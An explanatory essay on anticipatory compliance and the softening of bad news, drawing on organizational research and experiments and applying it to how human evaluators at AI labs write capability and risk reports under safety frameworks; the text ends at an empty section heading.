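# Anticipatory compliance and the upward distortion of risk information, in organizations and at AI labs

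## What is anticipatory compliance, and how does it differ from obeying orders, lying or staying silent?

Anticipatory compliance means acting on what one believes a superior wants, without being told to. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company tests whether a new model can break into a well-defended computer network by itself, and the model fails all twenty attempts. The failures are some evidence that the model lacks this capability, but they don't rule it out, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail twenty times in a row about one time in eight. The evaluator could therefore accurately write either "we found no clear evidence of this capability" or "we could not exclude this capability". The evaluator knows that the launch is nine days away, though nobody has mentioned the date in connection with the test, and sends management the report with the first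 sentence in it.

The choice of wording matters because most readers higher up will see only the sentence, not the twenty attempts. "No clear evidence" puts the burden of proof on the people worried about a danger, while "could not exclude" puts it on the people who want to launch.

Upward distortion is any change that makes the information reaching a superior differ systematically from what subordinates know or would conclude on their own. It can occur without anticipatory compliance, as when a manager hides a failed test to protect a bonus. Anticipatory compliance can also occur without distortion, as when an assistant books the early train because the director hates arriving late. The two overlap, and become a problem, in jobs that consist of telling a superior things the superior may not want to hear. The usual result is "shading", a report or judgment that moves part of the way toward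 the welcome answer.

### Four forms

Suppose that in three of the twenty attempts the model got past the last defence but then ran out of time. The evaluator could slant the report in four ways.

1. Omission: the report gives twenty failures and leaves out the three near misses.
2. Softened wording: the near misses stay in, as "some partial progress in a minority of runs".
3. Selective framing: every fact is there in neutral words, but the summary opens with the twenty failures and the near misses sit in an appendix.
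4. A changed private judgment: the evaluator looks at the near misses, comes to think they were flukes, and sincerely writes that the model lacks the capability.

An evaluator who obeys orders, lies or stays silent still knows something that the report does not convey. In anticipatory compliance, the evaluator has no such knowledge, which makes a difference when someone later looks for the problem.

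| What happened | What the evaluator believes | What goes up | What an investigator could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | The danger may be real | What the boss asked for | An instruction, and someone who received it |
| Deliberate lie | The danger may be real | A statement the evaluator thinks false | Data or notes that contradict it |
| Silence | The danger may be real | Nothing | A missing report, and a person who knows why |
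| Honest error | There is no danger | A mistaken statement | A mistake unrelated to anyone's wishes |
| Omission, softening or framing | The danger may be real | True sentences, tilted | A gap between the report and the evaluator's own view |
| Changed judgment | There is no danger | A sincere statement | No gap, in the files or in an interview |

Some of these categories overlap. An evaluator who chooses the words "no clear evidence" so that the boss will believe something the evaluator doubts has deceived the boss, even though the sentence is true. Shading a report does not require that intent. Omitting a fact is also close to staying silent, but the report still looks complete, whereas a missing report may prompt a question. Honest error can also lean in one direction, as when a badly built test understates danger every time. Unlike anticipatory compliance, the test would do so whatever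 the launch date.

With the first three forms, the information can still be recovered. In *Critical upward communication*, Tourish describes surveying staff at numerous companies and then presenting the results to senior managers. The managers tended to accept the good findings without question, but the bad ones often shocked them. Some argued that the data must be flawed because nobody had ever raised such problems with them. People further down the hierarchy showed little surprise. Tourish gives no counts, so this is an experienced observer's impression rather than a measurement, but it shows that middle managers and ordinary staff still knew about the problems that had been omitted or softened, and that a survey could bring them out.

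A survey would not reveal the distortion in the fourth case. Suppose an evaluator would have put the chance of a dangerous capability at 20% on the evidence alone, but their estimate has drifted to 5%. They will say 5% even if asked in confidence, under oath or in an anonymous questionnaire. There is no dissenter for an investigator to find or a whistleblower scheme to protect. The distortion is the difference between what the evaluator thinks and what they would have thought without knowing what the boss hoped for, and that second estimate can't be observed. The closest substitute is the estimate of an equally skilled colleague who sees the same evidence but doesn't know the launch date.

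A shift of this kind can be reasonable. A chief executive who thinks a model is safe may have seen evidence that the evaluator hasn't, so it can be sensible for the evaluator to give that opinion some weight. But the evaluator's report then reflects the chief executive's own opinion, and the chief executive may mistake it for independent confirmation.

### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the mechanism in the 1930s while considering how to measure influence. Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had remarked in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought this missed nearly all of the public's influence. Officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and because they guessed well, they seldom had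 to reverse course. Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions" holds that if an observer can trace even one reversal to a person or group, that person or group has probably influenced many other decisions that nobody had to reverse. Friedrich's *Man and His Government* (1963) has a whole chapter on the rule.

The phrase "anticipatory compliance" appears in *Rupert's Adventures in China* (2008), a book about the media owner Rupert Murdoch by Bruce Dover. Dover worked for Murdoch's News Corporation in China from 1992 to 1999, eventually as a vice president. In a passage reprinted in Slate's *Murdoch Minion Spikes Review of Murdoch Book*, he recalls that Murdoch very rarely gave senior editors instructions. Murdoch would reveal his own view in discussion, and editors who hoped to keep their jobs would act on it. "One didn't need to be instructed about what to do," Dover writes. The best-known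 exception fits Friedrich's rule fairly well. Murdoch ordered the publisher HarperCollins to drop a book by Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong. By Dover's account, as the Taipei Times (2008) relayed it, Murdoch had to give the order only because the usual system had broken down.

This is one insider's memoir, and it is less damning than the phrase suggests. *Corporate kowtowing fails to deliver*, a review of the book in The Financial Express, says Dover also maintains that Murdoch did not try to block critical reporting from China, though Murdoch did suggest that journalists also cover "positive aspects" of the country's rise. A good deal of anticipatory compliance begins with suggestions like this, which are weaker than an order but stronger than saying nothing.

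Japanese has a word for anticipatory compliance, *sontaku*. Carlson (2020) defines it as officials giving special treatment to a project because they believe a powerful person wants it and would be displeased otherwise. The word was obscure until 2017, when news broke that a school operator with ties to the prime minister's wife had bought state land appraised at 956 million yen for 134 million. The school's director told reporters that he did not think Prime Minister Shinzō Abe had intervened directly, and pointed to officials in the finance ministry. One of Carlson's translations of *sontaku*, "anticipated reactions", comes from Friedrich. He considered anticipation part of responsible administration, since a superior who delegates a decision expects the subordinate to work out what the superior would want. Matsuura (2023), in *Japanese Politics and "Sontaku"*, also connects *sontaku* to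 Friedrich's idea, and distinguishes explicit influence, where A acts to change what B does, from implicit influence, where B senses what A wants and does it.

Both scholars also show that anticipatory compliance is hard to prove or disprove. Matsuura notes that outsiders struggled to prove what the officials had anticipated. Carlson describes critics using the word without direct evidence of wrongdoing, while Abe had to prove that he had never said anything and looked more evasive with each denial. Because the explanation predicts no order and no paper trail, it fits almost any decision that pleases the boss, so one pleasing report is very weak evidence of anticipatory compliance. Better evidence has to come from comparisons, and the closest available are experiments on the MUM effect, the tendency to withhold, delay or soften bad news more than good news.

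### What an AI lab's safety procedure looks like

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, often called labs, have a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them. The core of the standard design is a set of if-then rules. If a measure of danger reaches one level, the protections must reach a matching level. The frameworks began as voluntary policies and now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office.

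The "if" in such a rule is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At Critical, it also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Someone has to judge what counts as "significantly" or "sufficiently" in each case.

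The consequences of crossing a threshold vary between companies and have changed over time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to following alone.

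A lab carries out a capability assessment, which combines tests with expert judgment, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A finding that it has not is called a rule-out. Real assessments contain wording similar to the invented evaluator's two sentences. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model, Astra, citing both internal evaluations and expert assessments. By September 1 it had run more tests and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had chosen the less comfortable wording early. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) use a graded scale, rating various kinds of hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "unlikely",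 "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". An assessor could move a finding one step along that scale without writing anything a critic could call false.

The next step is the launch-readiness decision, which is whether a model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. At OpenAI, staff prepare one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews both, estimates the remaining risk and advises on whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The underlying work has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, according to a spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the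 team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Some of this may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's own specialists draft a Risk Report on its deployed models, with a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable one. Colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

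So at both companies, specialists gather the evidence and write it up, and people who also run the business decide. That is a normal way to run a company and isn't by itself a sign of distortion. Many of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied don't make clear in their published frameworks who has the final say.

An incident report describes harm, a near miss or a failed safeguard, and it may go to managers, regulators or the public. Typically, the people who run the monitoring or discover the problem write the first version, and managers decide how serious the incident is and who else to tell. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats incident response and disclosure as part of the same system as the company's testing and monitoring. Anthropic also has a channel for reporting suspected breaches of its safety policy. Staff can report anonymously and choose a recipient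 outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and the board gets a quarterly update. An evaluator who had softened a finding could use that channel if they regretted it, but would see nothing to report if they had come to believe the softer version.

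## Why would someone shade a report that nobody asked them to shade?

The evaluator who wrote "no clear evidence" after twenty failed attempts had not been told to soften the report. Economists and psychologists have proposed several reasons why someone might still lean toward the milder wording, ranging from deliberate calculation about pay to changes of mind that the evaluator never notices. Several can affect the same person at once, but they depend on different conditions, so a company could remove one and leave the others in place.

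### Pay and promotion

An employee whose manager sets their bonus has a reason to please that manager. This can distort the employee's reports even when the manager has decisions to make and so should want to pay for accuracy. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how a manager who wants good work can end up rewarding agreement.

An employee can have a reason to shade a report when nobody can check the answer. A manager can compare a sales forecast with actual sales a year later, but may never find out how likely an AI model is to help someone build a weapon, because a year without an attack is about equally likely whether the risk is small or moderate. The manager still has to reward careful work, or the employee has little reason to do any, and can only compare the report with their own rough estimate. Careful reports will tend to be closer to that estimate than careless ones,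 since both people are trying to estimate the same risk. Rewarding closeness therefore encourages care, but it also encourages the employee to find out what the manager thinks.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far this can move a report. Suppose risk is a number, a score of 5 or more triggers stronger safeguards, and everyone considers all scores equally likely before seeing any evidence.

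- The employee's tests give an estimate, s, with an error variance of 1. (Error variance is the average squared error, so a smaller number means a more accurate estimate.)
- The boss's own estimate, b, is rougher, with an error variance of 4.
- The employee can't see b but picks up a hint of it, m, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. The hint differs from b with a further variance of 1.

If the errors are independent, an employee who wants the truth should weight each source by one divided by its variance. The tests have a variance of 1. The hint has a variance of 5 as evidence about the truth, because it carries the boss's error as well as its own. That gives:

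best estimate of the risk = 5/6 s + 1/6 m

An employee who wants to match the boss should reverse the weights. The variance between the hint and b is only 1, while the variance between the tests and b is 5, because the employee's error and the boss's error both separate them. So:

report closest to the boss's estimate = 1/6 s + 5/6 m

Now suppose the tests point to 8 and the hint points to 2. The employee's best estimate of the risk is 7, but reporting 3 benefits the employee most. The reported score falls below the threshold of 5, so the stronger safeguards are not applied.

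Shading leaves the boss worse informed. As an estimate of the true risk, the shaded report has an error variance of 3.5, compared with 0.83 for the honest one and 4 for the boss's unaided guess, so it adds almost nothing. A boss who knew the employee's exact formula could subtract their own opinion from the report, but what remained would be so noisy that it would reduce the error variance of the boss's estimate only from 4 to about 3.5. The raw test result would have reduced it to 0.8.

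A yes-man of this sort plays down a danger only when the boss already thinks it is small. If the tests point to a danger of 2 but the hint about the boss's view points to 8, the employee exaggerates, reporting 7 when the honest answer is 3.

Without a hint, the employee's best guess at b is s, so reporting honestly is also in the employee's interest. The economist Robin Hanson points out in the blog post *Why Yes Men* that a boss in this position should therefore hide any opinion until the last possible moment, and should keep employees from comparing estimates unless the work requires it. Hanson objects that real bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite, making their opinions clear and encouraging subordinates to talk to one another.

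Hanson suggests that bosses may want to display dominance by showing that they have everyone's full cooperation. Or they may be thinking of their own superiors, who can't check the truth either and who judge a manager partly by whether the staff agree. Managers look incompetent if their staff reach a different conclusion, so they make sure the staff know which conclusion to reach, while appearing to welcome dissent. Superiors who notice may say nothing, since they hired or promoted the manager. Even a chief executive has investors and customers to impress. If Hanson is right, many bosses would resist a rule that hid their views from staff, although the boss in Prendergast's model would welcome one.

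Hanson gives no data for either explanation, and a reader who commented on the post questioned whether yes-men are a widespread problem. The reader had worked in places where it was more fashionable to disagree with management, and thought this might be more common in engineering. This is one person's impression, but it may be relevant to AI labs because they employ a lot of engineers.

Block (2001) raises another objection in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, arguing that companies that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where no market corrects it. This argument is more convincing for sales forecasts than for rare disasters. A company that understates a small chance of catastrophe may make money for years, so the market doesn't provide the timely check on the truth whose absence creates yes-men.

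That condition also limits how much of a safety report the model can explain. Colleagues can check parts of a capability assessment, for instance by rerunning the twenty attempts. The pressure to shade should be greatest on the parts they can't check, such as whether an AI model would help a weapon-maker "significantly". The illustration also leaves out conscience and professional pride, and an employee with a lot of both would shade less than the formula implies. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. The desire to conform is also likely to make decisions more centralized, which seems natural if reports from below carry little independent information.

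An adviser can shade a recommendation even with no bonus at stake. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants almost exactly what the boss wants, but gives no weight to what the boss would gain by rejecting every proposal. The adviser leans toward proposals that will look better to the boss, even when both of them would be better off with a different one. Similarly, a safety team might, because it cares about safety, recommend a modest safeguard that management will probably accept over a better one that management might reject.

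### What happens to messengers

People who don't know what their boss thinks may still expect to suffer for delivering bad news, and they have some grounds for this. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) ran eleven experiments on how people see someone who delivers bad news without having caused it. In the first, which they preregistered, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read out the result. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

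*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of the later experiments. Participants imagined two nurses at a hospital appointment, one delivering the result of a skin biopsy and the other scheduling a follow-up. When the news was bad, only the nurse who delivered it became less likeable. In another scenario, airport staff announced a three-hour delay. Participants disliked the announcer more if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in the scheduled order. The researchers think that people try to make sense of unwelcome chance events and blame whoever is nearest.

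They may also suspect the messenger's motives. Participants in one experiment could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to believe that the assistant who told them so had hoped they would lose. In another of the experiments, people rated bearers of bad news as less competent. The dislike weakened when John and colleagues made the messenger's good intentions clear.

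An evaluator who reports an unexpected capability nine days before a launch is delivering the kind of surprise that made messengers especially unpopular in the experiments. If colleagues already suspect safety staff of wanting delays, they have a reason to distrust the evaluator's motives. But the experiments involved small stakes or imagined scenes, mostly among strangers, and the participants were not managers deciding on promotions. The results show that messengers have reason to worry, but not how much delivering bad news affects their careers or how often they respond by softening it.

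### Fear without a threat

Employees can learn that delivering bad news is risky without having done it themselves. At the retailer Marks & Spencer, whose profits collapsed in the late 1990s, people who reported directly to the chairman later admitted that they had avoided bringing him bad news because they feared his anger. Tourish and Robson cite this in *Critical upward feedback in organisations* as an example of what a culture of sycophancy can do. A newcomer to such a company could pick up the habit from colleagues without seeing the chairman lose his temper.

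Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied what people absorb in this way. An implicit voice theory is a taken-for-granted belief about when and why speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where such beliefs seemed to underlie employees' reluctance to make even suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then tested whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. In two further studies they built questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence at work beyond what other measures already explained. A summary by Agility Visual gives sample statements for most of the five, which run roughly as follows:

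- Whoever helped to design a process will probably take offence at suggestions for changing it.
- You should have solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- Raising a problem in front of your boss's own superiors makes your boss look bad.
- You shouldn't criticize something in front of the group without warning your boss first.
- Speaking up can damage your career.

The belief that you need solid data before speaking up matters most for risk reports, because early evidence of a new danger is rarely solid. An evaluator might leave out three near misses from twenty runs because three seems too few to bother management with. The evaluator could see this as scientific rigor and feel no fear. Detert and Edmondson describe something similar in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, where they write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or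 out of place".

Later tests gave mixed results. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) found in four organizations that the beliefs explained withholding beyond the effects of personality and workplace. They did not predict who would speak up in an experiment with written scenarios, although Glassenberg decided afterwards that the experiment had measured willingness to help instead. Surveys can also overstate such a link if the same person reports both the belief and the behavior, because someone who thinks of themselves as cautious will probably give cautious answers to both.

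Researchers also disagree about how much the current employer matters. Glassenberg found that members of the same team were no more alike in these beliefs than other people, and concluded that the workplace had little effect on them. If so, a manager who has never punished anyone will still face fear that employees learned under earlier bosses. But Knoll and colleagues, in *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, proposed a model of how teams and organizations come to share such beliefs. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted whether its members did. People may well hold both these group beliefs and a general view of authority, and the group beliefs are probably easier to change.

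### Wanting to please

People who don't fear their boss may still want the boss's approval. Ingratiation theory holds that people of lower status habitually exaggerate their agreement with people of higher status to gain influence with them. Tourish and Robson use the theory to explain what they found at a European health-care organization with 3,500 employees, where they surveyed 146 staff and held interviews and focus groups. Staff seldom gave senior managers informal feedback, and what they did give was too positive. The senior managers overestimated how much feedback they received and would not consider that it might be distorted. Managers can easily mistake flattery for an accurate report when it matches their opinion of themselves.

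The wish to please doesn't require a hierarchy. *Enhancing Others Through Information Selection* (2025) reports seven experiments in which 3,117 participants had to tell other people whether a test those people had taken was valid. Participants were more likely to pick information that the test was valid if the other person had done well, and that it was invalid if the person had done badly. They did this for people they liked or felt neutral about, but not for people described as having bad traits. A well-liked leader may therefore receive more flattering information than an unpopular one, at least from people who aren't afraid of either.

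The bias also disappeared when participants aimed to give accurate information. That counts against ingratiation as a major influence on professional evaluators, whose job is to be accurate. But their job may also include being a good colleague, and the experiments did not test what people do when accuracy conflicts with winning a boss's approval.

### Assuming the boss already knows

An employee can leave out a warning because it seems unnecessary. Tourish and Robson cite earlier research which found that many staff assumed senior managers knew more about important changes in the organization than the managers felt they did. Similarly, an evaluator might leave near misses out of a summary, assuming the head of safety has already seen them in the test logs. If everyone who has read the logs assumes this, nobody tells the head of safety about the near misses.

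A leader's confidence makes the mistake more likely, because a chief executive who calls a model safe sounds as if they have already heard and answered the objections. The research was about organizational change, though, so any estimate of how common the mistake is with technical risks would be a guess.

### Coming to believe the welcome answer

In all of these cases the evaluator still knows about the near misses and could describe them if asked. Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one has a reason to prefer, can remove that knowledge. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews experiments by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues that measured this bias. The researchers gave people several rounds of true information about how their IQ ranked against others' and paid them for stating their beliefs accurately. People adjusted their beliefs too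 little after bad news and closer to the correct amount after good news. A significant fraction then paid to avoid learning their exact rank. When the researchers assigned ranks at random, so that a rank carried no information about the person, the bias disappeared.

Evidence from the American housing bubble suggests that specialists do this too. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Bénabou cites, studied when people bought and sold their own homes. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell, than real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. The managers would hardly have put their own savings into housing if they had privately expected a crash.

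Bénabou's main contribution is a model of how such beliefs spread through a group. Everyone sees the same warning about a shared project and can either accept it or find reasons to discount it. People care about the final outcome, but they also feel hope or dread while they wait for it. Other members' responses change how painful the warning is to accept. If they ignore it and carry on with a harmful project, anyone who accepts it has to live with knowing that colleagues are about to make things worse.

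Some invented numbers make this concrete. If everyone carries on, the project will be worth 1 to each member in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, and before any news arrives the chance of good conditions is 80%. Four-fifths of each member's result depends on what the others do. Carrying on costs 0.1 in effort, and hope or dread counts for a quarter as much as the outcome itself. Then bad news arrives. One member's total payoff is:

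| | Others accept the news and stop | Others deny it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| This member accepts it and stops | 0 | −1.00 |
| This member denies it and carries on | −0.05 | −0.95 |

For someone among realists, denial brings 0.25 in hope but takes 0.1 in effort and adds 0.2 in losses, so it leaves them worse off. Among deniers, a realist loses 0.8 through the others' actions and another 0.2 in dread. Joining the deniers means a full loss of 1 plus the same effort, but hope while waiting is worth 0.15. The hope is weaker here because people who habitually dismiss bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. Denial is now slightly better. Each pattern sustains itself once established, although everyone does far worse under denial.

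In general, both patterns are possible for some strength of hope and dread if (1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L). Here q is the prior chance of good news, H and L are the project's values in good and bad conditions, and a is the share of a member's result that depends on their own work. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8. If the project would still be worth something in bad conditions, other people's optimism does some good and makes the bad news easier to accept, so denial is self-limiting and some of it can be useful for morale.

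Bénabou shows that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, as does realism. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager misjudges the project, while the manager loses little if workers put in too much effort. The way workers handle bad news therefore depends heavily on how the manager handles it, and they have much less influence on the manager. Bénabou contrasts this with Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which workers distort their reports but never adopt the manager's belief. A confidential interview could expose the distortion in Prendergast's model but not the denial in Bénabou's, because those workers believe what they report.

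The model may also explain why a group would punish a dissenter who is right. Once members have committed themselves, a reminder of the bad news takes away their hope without recovering what they have invested. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

Bénabou's model can't explain how a boss stays unaware of near misses that only the evaluator saw, because everyone in the model sees the same warning. It works best when members have a large stake in the group and few ways to leave, so an engineer with three other job offers has less reason to ignore a warning. Very bad news can end a group's denial, though it can also deepen it in a tightly bound group. A second version of the model, in which people avoid information before it arrives rather than selectively forgetting it, gives similar results.

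Evidence for the group effect is much weaker than evidence for the individual bias. Bénabou wrote that no formal study had examined motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries into failures such as Enron and the space shuttle disasters. Investigators study such organizations because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often groups explain away a warning and no disaster follows, or how often they heed one.

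## What do controlled experiments show?

Controlled experiments have a comparison group, which case studies of disasters rarely include. A researcher can decide at random who has bad news to deliver, or who knows the boss's opinion, and then check whether those people behave differently from the rest. Some experiments measure whether people pass on bad news. Others measure what opinion people state to someone who controls their pay, or how they interpret evidence once they know which answer is welcome.

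### Passing on bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser took the name "MUM effect" from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's 1970 experiment. While a participant worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that someone who was out of the room should phone home. One group heard that the news from home was good, and the other heard that it was bad. Soon that person, who was secretly working with the researchers, walked in. Of the 36 participants, 35 passed on the message to call. But 82% of those with good news said it was good, while only 26% of those with bad news said it was bad, even after the newcomer asked if they knew anything else.

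Most people in the bad-news group delivered a true but incomplete message, like an evaluator who reports twenty failed attempts and leaves out three near misses. If the groups were about equal in size, each percentage is based on about 18 people, and the true gap could plausibly be between 30 and 80 percentage points.

In a follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee, participants always passed on good news to the person it concerned, but passed on bad news only half the time. When an uninvolved third person came back instead, 85% of participants explained the message, including whether it was good or bad. Participants were mainly reluctant to give bad news to the person it would hurt. This may explain why the problems that shocked senior managers in Tourish's surveys did not surprise staff further down.

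Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, timed how long 165 participants waited before telling a friend or a stranger their score on a phony test. Participants waited longer before giving a low score than a high one, and whether the listener was a friend made no clear difference. Recordings showed that some of them also questioned whether the test was valid, but only when the score was low. An AI evaluator could similarly look for bugs in a test only when a model does alarmingly well.

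Dibble ran another experiment, with 114 participants, that added a middling score to test whether the delay came from eagerness to share good news rather than reluctance to share bad news. Delay and reluctance both rose fairly steadily as the score fell, so people hesitated somewhat even over mediocre news.

It is less clear whom the hesitation protects. Earlier research, mostly on strangers, suggested that messengers were protecting themselves from the listener's disapproval. Dibble (2017) got a different answer in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*. Students imagined accidentally seeing the exam score of a close friend who needed 75% to graduate on time. Among the 309 students analyzed, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame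 did, with standardized coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12.

That comparison supports only limited conclusions, because Dibble's analysis pooled the students with good news and those with bad news. Someone announcing a pass has no reason to fear upsetting anybody, so this fear would correlate with reluctance even if it didn't cause it. The friend was also responsible for failing, so the messenger had little reason to expect blame, whereas an evaluator whose finding could delay a launch has more reason to expect it. The motive matters because anonymous reporting should help people who are protecting themselves, but an evaluator who hates to spoil months of a colleague's work may soften the report even if nobody will know who wrote it.

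The participants who gave out test scores were doing an assigned job, and they were still slower to deliver bad news. Head and colleagues also gave their messengers a duty to report, by having 35 students play middle managers who had to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students delivered bad news in person more often than by phone or memo, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In an experiment by Cynthia Fisher, superiors gave feedback sooner to poor performers than to good ones, but Dibble cites the same experiment as evidence that people soften negative information. A duty to report may therefore overcome some of the reluctance, though it may not keep the message accurate. In both Head's and Fisher's experiments, messengers passed news down the hierarchy, where they presumably have less to fear.

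### Agreeing with whoever sets the pay

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) tested whether people change a stated opinion to please someone who controls their pay. Engineering and business students in Lyon first rated four topics from 1 to 100: a painting, a piece of reggae, a proposed carbon tax and a proposal to give illegal immigrants legal status. The researchers then put them in groups of three workers and a manager. In each round, the workers learned the manager's rating of one topic and answered two quiz questions. They could then revise their own rating before the manager saw it. The manager gave one worker 10 points and the other two 5 points each, a difference worth about 28 euro cents.

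Some workers might move toward the manager's opinion out of politeness, or because it made them reconsider. To measure this, the researchers ran a version in which the workers' pay depended only on chance.

| When worker and manager had started out disagreeing | Manager sets pay | Chance sets pay |
|---|---|---|
| Worker moved toward the manager's opinion | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Worker matched it exactly | 11.2% | 4.6% |

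Workers moved toward the manager's view nearly a third of the time even when they had nothing to gain, and the prospect of a reward raised that rate by 25 percentage points.

Managers rewarded agreement even though they earned a fixed wage and had no financial reason to do so. In a version where workers could not revise their ratings, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the higher payment by 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for having the best quiz score. When managers knew that workers could revise their ratings, agreement still added 10 points. *Ingratiation* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014), the published version of the study, reports that tying managers' pay to the workers' scores reduced the benefit of agreeing but did not eliminate it.

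In Prendergast's model of yes-men, a manager rewards agreement because it is a sign of careful work. In the experiment, many managers rewarded agreement about a reggae song, even though a worker's opinion of the song gives no information about their work on the quiz. The workers had just been reminded of their original ratings, so the experiment shows a change in what they said, not in what they thought.

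The workers also gave up very little by changing their opinions. They were less likely to change an opinion they had said mattered to them. Charging one point, less than 6 cents, for any change raised the share who kept their original opinion from 37% to 64%. An evaluator would presumably defend a finding about weapons more firmly than a view on reggae, but would also have a much larger bonus at stake than 28 cents.

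### Reading the evidence differently

Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a client was likely to stay in business and told them what the partner, their superior, thought. Some learned the partner's view before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it before rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments also agreed with it more.

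The most likely explanation is that auditors who already knew the partner's view interpreted the evidence to fit it. A wish to please the partner doesn't alone explain the difference, because auditors in either group could have agreed with the partner. Respect for the partner's experience doesn't explain it either, since the opinion was equally informative whenever they learned it. Those who learned it later may also have hesitated to contradict their own ratings, which could account for part of the gap in final judgments.

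Small changes in how someone reads each piece of evidence can add up. Suppose an evaluator has ten independent test results that, read neutrally, favor neither "safe" nor "dangerous". Knowing that the chief executive thinks the model is safe makes each result look slightly reassuring, enough to multiply the odds of "safe" by 1.1. After ten results, the odds have risen from even to about 2.6 to 1 (1.1 to the tenth power), so the evaluator puts the chance that the model is safe at 72% instead of 50%. A reviewer who checked any single result would find very little to object to.

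In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors anticipate this effect. They expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but they did not expect subordinates who learned the supervisor's view earlier to agree more. So a manager who worries about yes-men might still share an opinion at the start of a project, without expecting the timing to increase agreement.

People distort evidence in this way even when they have no boss to please. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) found in *Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons* that professionals who were leaning toward one of two options interpreted new information as favoring it. They did this almost as much in professional decisions as in other ones, and seemed unaware of it. Auditors distorted less than salespeople. But making auditors accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would,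 did not reduce their distortion, perhaps because they already worked as if someone would check. A partner's early opinion may distort an auditor's judgment simply by making the auditor lean toward one option.

### Scoring for the side that pays

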